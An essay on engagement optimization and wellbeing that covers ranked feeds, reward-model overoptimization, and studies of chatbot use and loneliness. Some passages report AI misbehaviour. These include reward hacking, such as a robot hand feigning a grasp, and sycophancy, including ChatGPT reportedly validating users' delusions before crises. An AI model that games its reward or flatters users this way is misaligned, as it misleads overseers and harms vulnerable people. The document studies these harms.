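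The guarantee depends on numbers the company may not have. The company has to know which designs to trust and how large the average error is, and both require some measure of wellbeing. Demski and Garrabrant also warn that lowering f increases the risk while appearing to improve performance, until the system fails, possibly without warning. A product team under pressure to raise engagement would be tempted to lower f.

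Repeating the choice creates another problem, because the bound applies to only one choice from one trusted set. If the company launches the chosen design, draws up a new set of similar designs and picks again every week, each choice may be safe while the product changes a lot over a year. To prevent this, the company would have to keep the original trusted set or check wellbeing again before trusting a new one.

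### Measuring wellbeing directly

The company would need none of these remedies if it could optimize wellbeing itself. Testing every feature for its effect on wellbeing is hopeless when the effects are this small, but testing many features together is easier. The company could keep a randomly chosen group of users on an old version of the product for a year or more and compare their wellbeing with everyone else's. If the new features had raised use from two hours to three and lowered wellbeing by 0.07 points, the company would need about 290,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss. If they had raised use from two hours to seven, about 600 would be enough, because the loss would be larger.

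Like the experiments on quitting, this comparison would miss harms that spread from one user to another. The company would also have to repeat the measurement as the product changes. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of collecting fresh human judgments and retraining the reward model at regular intervals. With k rounds over the same total distance d, the final true score is higher by β·d·log k if the other numbers stay constant. Going from one round to ten therefore helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports that retraining slows the decline but the gains shrink with each round.

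A wellbeing questionnaire is also a proxy. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. A company that chose its features by questionnaire scores might end up with features that put people in a good mood just before they answer. It could reduce this risk by using the scores to check the product occasionally rather than to choose every feature.

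## Have engagement-ranked feeds pushed people past the best level of use?

The inverted U describes the effect of real feeds on people only if ranking posts by predicted engagement increases use, the extra use falls on people who are near or past the level at which their wellbeing peaks, and their wellbeing drops as a result. Experiments leave little doubt that ranking increases use, and heavy users probably account for much of the increase. But no published experiment shows that a feed has lowered anyone's wellbeing by increasing their hours of use, and most of those that measured wellbeing changed people's hours too little to detect such an effect.

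### How much ranking adds to use

The simplest test is to give some users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, and compare their use with everyone else's. Twitter began such an experiment in 2016. In a 2022 analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite, users with the chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. When Facebook and Instagram tried the same thing in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Short trials understate the effect. In a 2018 Facebook experiment, use had fallen by only 3% after ten days, but it was still falling when the experiment ended.

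These experiments compare whole ranking systems, which do more than predict engagement. The ordinary feeds also push down some low-quality posts, and switching to a chronological feed removes part of that filter. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), people with chronological feeds in the 2020 experiments saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, though less incivility on Facebook. Some may have spent less time on the platforms because their feeds had become worse.

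Removing ranking may also fail to reverse its effects. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment on X (formerly Twitter). Moving people from a chronological feed to the ranked one raised their engagement, but moving people the other way had no comparable effect. One reason is that the ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after the switch. If this is common, experiments that remove ranking underestimate how much engagement it added.

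The effect on a person's whole day is smaller than these percentages suggest. People in the 2020 experiment on quitting Facebook averaged 51 minutes of use a day, so a 20% cut would save about ten minutes. If three quarters of that time went to other apps, as it did when people quit, total app use would fall by only two or three minutes. But those other apps rank their feeds too. If every company switched to chronological feeds at once, people would have no ranked feed to move to, so the combined effect of ranking could be much larger than any experiment on a single app can show.

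Changing a platform's ranking doesn't always reduce use. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some kept their usual feeds, while others got one of five alternatives, such as a feed that moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up or one that added reliable news. On average, the alternatives cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. The increase on X was about a tenth of the time these people spent there on their computers, so X's own ranking evidently didn't maximize their use.

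A company that wants people to keep coming back for years also has reason to remove some of the posts they click on most. When YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook found something similar when it switched off several quality filters for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. Writing in Lawfare, people who have worked at large platforms or studied them dispute that companies rank for engagement alone, arguing that a company that wants its platform to last has to keep it healthy. They have a point, but the YouTube and Facebook results show only that clickbait is bad for long-run use, not that long-run use is good for people.

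### Who gets the extra hours

Heavy users account for a large share of the hours that girls reported in the PISA survey. If we place each group at the middle of its range, and the top group at eight hours, the 18% of girls above five hours on a weekday account for about 42% of the total, and girls above three hours account for 73%. If a feed lengthened every girl's use by the same percentage, nearly three quarters of the added hours would go to girls who already spend more than three hours a day. In the English survey, wellbeing peaked at just under two hours of weekday smartphone use. The students overestimated their hours, so these shares are approximate.

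It is less certain whether ranking lengthens everyone's use by the same percentage. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, participants from several platforms said that frequent and occasional users often respond very differently to a change in ranking. Others thought that most changes had fairly similar percentage effects across groups.

Someone who is past the average peak may not be past their own, so it helps to know whether people think they use too much. The best evidence comes from "Digital Addiction", a 2022 paper by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song. They ran an experiment on about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. It covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

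One group received a tool for setting daily limits on their future use of these apps, and cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. This suggests they had self-control problems, since people who always do what they planned wouldn't need the tool. The economists also paid some participants to use the apps less for three weeks. Their use fell by nearly an hour a day and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Using these results in a model of behaviour, the economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This is higher than 16% partly because people don't fully foresee their overuse, and because overuse strengthens the habit over time.

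Nobody in the experiment had an unranked feed, so the 31% can't be read as the effect of ranking. It also measures use beyond what people would have chosen in advance, which may differ from use that makes them unhappy. On the phone curve, someone who cut 31% from three hours a day would end up near the peak but gain only 0.07 points, or 0.007 SD. Someone who cut 31% from seven hours would gain about a point, or 0.11 SD. If the curve is causal and self-control problems account for the same share of everyone's use, nearly all the harm falls on the heaviest users.

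Platforms offer time limits and break reminders, but these help only if people use them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, for most settings that affect feeds, no more than a few per cent of users change them. An internal Meta document from 2021, which surfaced in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, shows how much the default matters. When people had to choose to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so, compared with 35% who left it hidden when that was the default.

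Even a default does little if it is easy to override. In 2023 TikTok gave users under 18 a 60-minute daily limit, which they could extend by entering a passcode. In TikTok's tests, the tool reduced teenagers' use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024. A reminder to take a break probably does even less, since a single tap dismisses it.

### What people say they want to see

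If ranking raised use by finding posts people value, the extra time might do them good. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether ranking finds such posts in a study of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

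People rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 SD higher than the chronological ones, and they rated ranked political tweets 0.18 SD lower than chronological political tweets. The ranked tweets also made people feel more of every emotion the researchers asked about, but anger increased more than twice as much (0.27 SD) as happiness (0.12 SD).

Twitter's ranking greatly increased the number of posts people viewed while barely improving how much they wanted to see each one. This counts against the idea that engagement is a good measure of value, but it isn't evidence that ranking made users worse off. People still wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more overall, and wanting to see a tweet is very different from being satisfied with one's life. The people in the study also rated only 20 or so tweets in one sitting, so their ratings can't measure the effect of spending an extra half hour reading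 tweets.

Milli and colleagues also re-sorted the same tweets by what people said they wanted to see. The new feed contained less anger and more happiness. Its political tweets were also less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Giving people what they say they want may therefore have its own drawbacks.

An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 comes closer to the extremal pattern. Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Users were less likely than average to answer "good" and more likely to answer "bad" about posts that reached very large audiences, especially the top 1% or 2%. However, they were judging a post's effect on the world rather than on themselves.

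### Experiments that changed ranking and measured wellbeing

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook had reduced the time people spent on it by roughly 50 million hours a day, partly by showing fewer viral videos. Facebook had about 1.4 billion daily users, so the cut averaged around two minutes a day per user. That month the company also announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", which in practice meant posts likely to draw comments, reactions and shares, particularly among friends and family.

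Facebook then surveyed 100,000 people, comparing users who had the new ranking with a group who had gone without it for six months, and found no difference in general wellbeing, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In another test, the new ranking raised the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. The change had also replaced one measure of engagement with another. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published internal warnings that the new ranking rewarded outrage, and that year Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher for being likely to draw comments or shares.

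Stray and colleagues measured wellbeing with five questions about the past two weeks, such as how often people had felt calm or had woken up rested. Across the five alternative feeds, the average effect on wellbeing was −0.003 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.03. People with the altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 SD), mainly those whose feeds contained added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

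This is good evidence that changing what people see on a computer for a few months has little effect on their wellbeing. It is almost no evidence about the effect of time spent, because total time on the three platforms fell by only 11 seconds a day. The extension also couldn't change the feeds on people's phones, where most social media use takes place.

An experiment that removed ranking entirely would change people's hours more, but probably still not enough to produce a detectable change in wellbeing. Suppose a chronological feed reduces someone's use by ten minutes a day and none of that time goes to other apps. On the steeper estimate for English teenagers above the peak, their wellbeing would rise by 0.09 points, or 0.009 SD. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, researchers would need about 180,000 people in each group, more than Facebook surveyed in total. A reduction of two minutes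 a day, the size of the 2018 cut, would have about a fifth of that effect. We would therefore expect the null results whether heavy use did no harm or the whole falling side of the English curve were causal.

If ranking a single feed adds only minutes to a person's day, that limits how much of the harm we can blame on it. Most of a heavy user's hours must then come from something else, such as the endless supply of posts, the habit of checking, or the fact that everyone they know is there. But an average can hide a larger effect on a few people. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users, and that diet videos that are harmless to most people could badly affect someone with an eating disorder.

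### Products that people use but wish did not exist

Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, argues that heavy use, which companies sometimes treat as a sign that people value a product, can be misleading even when users know exactly what they are doing. He relies on a study by Bursztyn and colleagues, in which students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for a month by themselves but would have paid $28 for their whole college to leave it, and $10 for their whole college to leave Instagram. Almost two thirds of active TikTok users and almost half of active Instagram users would have been better off if the platform had disappeared from their college.

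Sunstein compares this to a party on Saturday. You might wish nobody had organised it, but once your friends are going you would rather go too, because staying away could offend the host or leave you out of new friendships. Bursztyn and colleagues call a product like this a product trap.

The average student is $59 worse off if they quit TikTok alone, but $28 better off if their whole college quits. Being the only non-user is therefore $87 worse than being at a college without TikTok. Most of the apparent value of using TikTok comes from not being left out, which matters because so many other students use it.

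A trap of this kind can make people worse off even if more use never lowers anyone's own wellbeing. In an invented example, suppose that each hour a person spends on an app raises their wellbeing by 0.2 points, but each hour their friends spend on average lowers it by 0.3, because more of the group's plans and jokes move online. Everyone starts at 7. If they all use the app for two hours, they all score 6.8. Anyone who quits alone drops to 6.4, so nobody quits, although they would all return to 7 if they quit together. A company that tests a feature that increases use on a few scattered users would find that it makes them happier, but launching it to everyone would make everyone less happy. A time limit would help only if it covered a whole group of friends or a school.

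The number of real users in this position is uncertain. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report 2026* notes that nobody has replicated the study, and college students may depend on a shared social scene more than most people do. Money is also an awkward measure of what social media is worth. In a survey by Sunstein, the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use the platform but would want $99 to give it up. He suspects that many of the low answers were protests against paying for something that had always been free.

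In the first of the Facebook experiments, participants felt better after a month off Facebook, but the median payment they wanted to stay off for another month fell only from $100 to about $86. They may have been reluctant to stay off while other people were still on it, as in a product trap. But Sunstein also suggests that they may have valued keeping up with politics and family, even if doing so made them feel somewhat worse. If so, the wellbeing questionnaire doesn't measure everything that matters to people.

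### The 2026 verdict against Meta and Google

A court can consider whether a product harmed a particular person, which experiments that measure average effects cannot show. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found for a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube when she was young. According to Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026), she argued that Meta and Google had built in features to maximize young users' engagement, and that the resulting compulsive use had worsened her mental health.

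The jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn users of the dangers, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Asks California Judge to Throw out Landmark Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). It set damages at $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for Google. Half of the total was punitive, which the jury could award because it also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Snap and TikTok were also defendants but settled.

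In effect, the jurors accepted that a design meant to raise engagement had raised one user's engagement and harmed her. They did not have to decide whether the average teenager is worse off, or at how many hours harm begins. The trial was the first of several test cases, which lawyers use to judge how similar claims are likely to end. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators. That case differed because the harm doesn't depend on how long a child spends on an app.

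Meta's defence on the facts is close to the argument Odgers makes about research. In a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), the company called teenagers' mental health "profoundly complex" and said nobody can link it to a single app. Google said YouTube is a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site.

Meta also told The American Bazaar (2026) that the case was an attempt to get around the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what their users post. The woman's lawyers had focused on the platforms' design. In June the trial judge held that Section 230 did not bar her claims and refused to order a new trial, according to Mealey's *Challenges To $6M Verdict Rejected In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Meta appealed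 on July 7, and Fortune (2026) reports that YouTube followed less than a week later, so a higher court may still overturn the verdict.

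## Does chatbot use show the same pattern?

People mostly use chatbots to get something done. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, looking things up and writing made up about 77% of use. Relationships and personal reflection came up in 1.9% of messages. An hour with a chatbot can be spent fixing a spreadsheet or confiding in a simulated boyfriend, so total hours are an even rougher measure here than for social media.

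Most findings about heavy chatbot use come from people who chose how much to chat. The main experiments have instead assigned the type of chatbot, the topic of conversation, or whether to use a chatbot at all. These experiments can show that chatbots affect people, but they don't show how wellbeing changes with daily hours of use.

### The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, voice chat in which ChatGPT sounded neutral, or voice chat in which it sounded livelier. They also randomly assigned people to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They asked everyone to chat for at least five minutes a day and tracked loneliness, time with other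 people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes trouble in a person's life.

The participants held 31,857 conversations, slightly more than one per person per day. Those who used the chatbot most tended to be lonelier, socialize less, and show more dependence and problematic use. People who were lonely at the start also tended to do worse.

The type of conversation also mattered. According to a summary from the MIT Media Lab, personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence and problematic use at moderate levels of use. Impersonal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. Perhaps people come to rely on a chatbot more when they ask it for help with everything than when they tell it about their day.

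The trial did not randomize how long participants chatted beyond the five minutes, so selection could explain the link between heavy use and loneliness. Someone going through a break-up, for instance, may both chat more and become lonelier. The same summary lists duration among the factors for which the trial can't establish causation.

Dependence and problematic use have another weakness as outcomes, because they partly describe heavy use itself. A person who can't stop using a chatbot will score high on both and will also spend a lot of time on it. The link with loneliness is more informative because people can be lonely without using a chatbot at all.

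### Why the voice result is not yet an inverted U

The voice groups produced the result closest to an inverted U. Voice use was associated with better wellbeing than text when people used it briefly, but with worse outcomes when they used it for long periods each day. Readers could easily conclude that a little voice chat is good for people and a lot is bad.

But people who speak to a chatbot can be less lonely than people who type at low use, and lonelier at high use, even if neither group does best with a moderate amount. In an invented example, loneliness among people who type starts at 2.20 and rises by 0.01 for each daily minute of use, while loneliness among people who speak starts at 2.10 and rises by 0.02. The speakers are less lonely up to ten minutes a day and lonelier after that, but loneliness rises from the first minute in both groups.

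Comparing voice and text users at each length of use isn't fully random either. If a pleasant voice draws people into longer chats, the voice users who still stop after five minutes may be the ones who have other people to spend time with. They would then be less lonely than people who type for five minutes, even if voice had no effect on loneliness. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text avoids this problem, but it gives only an average effect and doesn't show how the effect changes with length of use.

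### Heavy users of ChatGPT

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary use of ChatGPT, focusing on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with it in real time. They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness or affectionate language, and followed about 6,000 heavy users for three months. Users counted as heavy once they ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on any day.

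Signs of emotional involvement were more common among these heavy users than among randomly chosen voice users, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of those signs. Most of the people studied used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways. In a survey with 4,076 responses, heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did.

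Phang and colleagues did not assign anyone to use ChatGPT heavily, and the survey was voluntary. The conversations show how attached some people are to ChatGPT, but not whether they were happier before they started using it.

### Surveys of young people and adults

In the largest recent survey of young people, Gallup asked more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries about AI companionship rather than hours of use (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without one had used AI as a companion, more than three quarters of companion users would still have had such a friendship, though people with friends can be lonely too.

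A teenager may turn to a chatbot because she is lonely, or become lonely because she talks to it instead of her friends, and the survey can't show which. Comparing people who use AI as a friend with people who don't also gives only two points, too few to show a peak.

In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) compared depression scores across levels of AI use. They surveyed 20,847 Americans in spring 2025, using a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After adjusting for differences such as age and income, they found that people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher (about 0.16 SD) than people who never used it, while those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher (about 0.13 SD) than people who never used it.

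Symptoms were therefore no worse in the most frequent group. This is only weak evidence against the idea that harm grows with use, because "several times a day" could mean three quick questions and "every day" could mean one long evening. Poverty is unlikely to explain daily users' higher scores, since they tended to be richer and better educated. But depression may lead people to use AI, as Perlis and colleagues acknowledge. They asked about use for work, school and personal purposes, and only personal use was significantly associated with symptoms.

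*Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no link between how often students used AI and their depressive symptoms, but symptoms varied slightly with what they used it for. Students who used AI to search for information or translate had fewer symptoms, while those who used it for companionship had more (a coefficient of 0.039). Writing assistance (0.060) and programming (0.057) were more strongly associated with symptoms than companionship was.

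### Companion apps over time

Companion apps let people talk with a simulated friend, partner or fictional character, so their users differ from the typical ChatGPT user. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed users of Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps, and found that using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower wellbeing, more strongly among intensive users. Heavier use may do more harm or, as the paper acknowledges, people with lower wellbeing may be more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and to use them intensively.

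*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 answered the second. After the researchers accounted for earlier wellbeing and current use, they found no significant direct link between how intensively people had used chatbots at the first survey and their wellbeing at the second (−0.03 on a standardized scale). They did find small indirect links. People who used chatbots intensively at the first survey tended to still do so at the second, and those who were intensive users at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing.

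In the title, sustained companionship "predicts" lower wellbeing, which is a stronger claim than the design supports. The researchers measured current chatbot use, time with other people and final wellbeing in the same survey, so the lower wellbeing could have come first. Nearly two thirds of the original sample had also dropped out.

In another study, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year. 404 Media reports that higher chatbot use was linked with more loneliness.

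### Trials that add or remove a chatbot

If a little chatbot use is better than none, giving people a chatbot should make them feel better. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with first-year students. Some chatted daily with "Sam", a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend, some texted another first-year student they didn't know, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end.

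The chatbot thus gave short-term relief but no lasting gain in the outcome it seemed best suited to improve. A smaller experiment, *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, also compared friendly AI chats with journaling and found no significant difference in loneliness or dependency. Neither trial gives much evidence that wellbeing first rises with use, as the inverted U predicts, though both studied friendly conversation, a small part of what people do with chatbots.

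Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether people had used ChatGPT on other devices. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group, whose members also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. The longer break had no significant effect on mood or broader wellbeing.

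This result is more surprising than it would be for companion apps, because these people mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Some participants wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead of asking the chatbot as usual. This is displacement again, but the chatbot may displace people's reasons to talk to somebody more than their time to do it.

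If the relation is an inverted U, heavy users should gain most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues tested this and found no evidence that the effect of stopping on loneliness depended on usual daily time (coefficient 0.002, p = 0.965). But the margin of error, calculated from the published figures, is roughly 0.1 SD either way for each SD of daily use, so the benefit could be about twice as large for fairly heavy users as for average ones without the trial detecting it. Participants also estimated their own daily time, and the trial excluded anyone below 15 minutes, the range where a benefit from light use would be easiest to find.

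Account age did matter, since people with older ChatGPT accounts became less lonely when they stopped using it. Habits that build up over years may matter more than minutes of use per day. But account age wasn't randomized, and early users may differ from later ones in other ways.

As in the trials of quitting social media, people's expectations may have affected their answers. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%), probably because the 14-day group had an $80 bonus to wait for. Correcting for dropout gave similar results.

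### A trial that varied the dose of friendliness

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned people different doses of chatbot friendliness rather than of time. They altered the internal activity of a language model to create five versions, ranging from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (warm, emotional and eager for a relationship). In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

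Engagement and attachment followed clear inverted U curves as friendliness increased, but wellbeing did not. People found the moderately friendly version, at about +0.5, the most appealing and became most attached to it, while the warmest version put them off. A company that adjusted friendliness to maximize engagement would therefore stop well short of the extreme.

In the first conversation, participants rated friendly versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than distant ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants also reported more sadness over time about the conversations ending. About 23% liked their chatbot less over time while becoming more attached to it. A developer who relied on ratings from first conversations would overestimate how much people would enjoy a friendly chatbot a month later.

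Wellbeing barely differed between the friendly and distant versions (0.00 SD for emotional health and 0.04 SD for social health, neither significant). Because this comparison groups the two friendly versions together and the two distant ones together, it can't by itself show whether wellbeing peaks at moderate friendliness. Everyone also chatted for the same few minutes, so it can't show the effect of talking to a chatbot all evening. Discussing emotional topics instead of politics did lead to slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 SD.

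People can also prefer a sycophantic chatbot, one that readily affirms whatever they think, even when it doesn't help them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. People who used sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Yet when offered a choice of response styles, a majority picked the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood. Optimizing for what users choose would therefore be enough to cause this harm, even without extreme hours of use.

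### What OpenAI says it optimizes

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people get what they came for. It adds, "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." This is plausible for a company that sells subscriptions, because a subscriber who gets an answer in two minutes pays as much as one who stays for an hour, and costs less to serve.

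But OpenAI also treats people coming back daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and this too is a measure of engagement. Everyone in the trial by Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT every day, so a company counting daily returns would count them all as successes, yet they became less lonely without it. They may still have had good reasons to return, since a loneliness scale doesn't measure how much easier a chatbot made their work.

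In the same statement, OpenAI acknowledged that an update earlier in 2025 had made the model too agreeable. It withdrew the update, changed how it used feedback, and said it was working to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment. OpenAI had apparently given too much weight to momentary approval, a failure closer to those in the reward-model experiments than to the inverted-U relation between hours of use and wellbeing.

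A *New York Times* investigation gives a less flattering account. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had optimized the chatbot specifically to raise interaction rates. It identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. Both accounts can be accurate, since a company can disregard how long people use its product and still push them to use it more often.

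The cases are serious, and trials of a few hundred or a few thousand people could easily miss harm this rare. But the cases can't show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, because it had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025 and some of them would have had a crisis anyway. To find out whether the push for engagement made crises more common, researchers would need to compare users who received the more agreeable model with similar users who did not.
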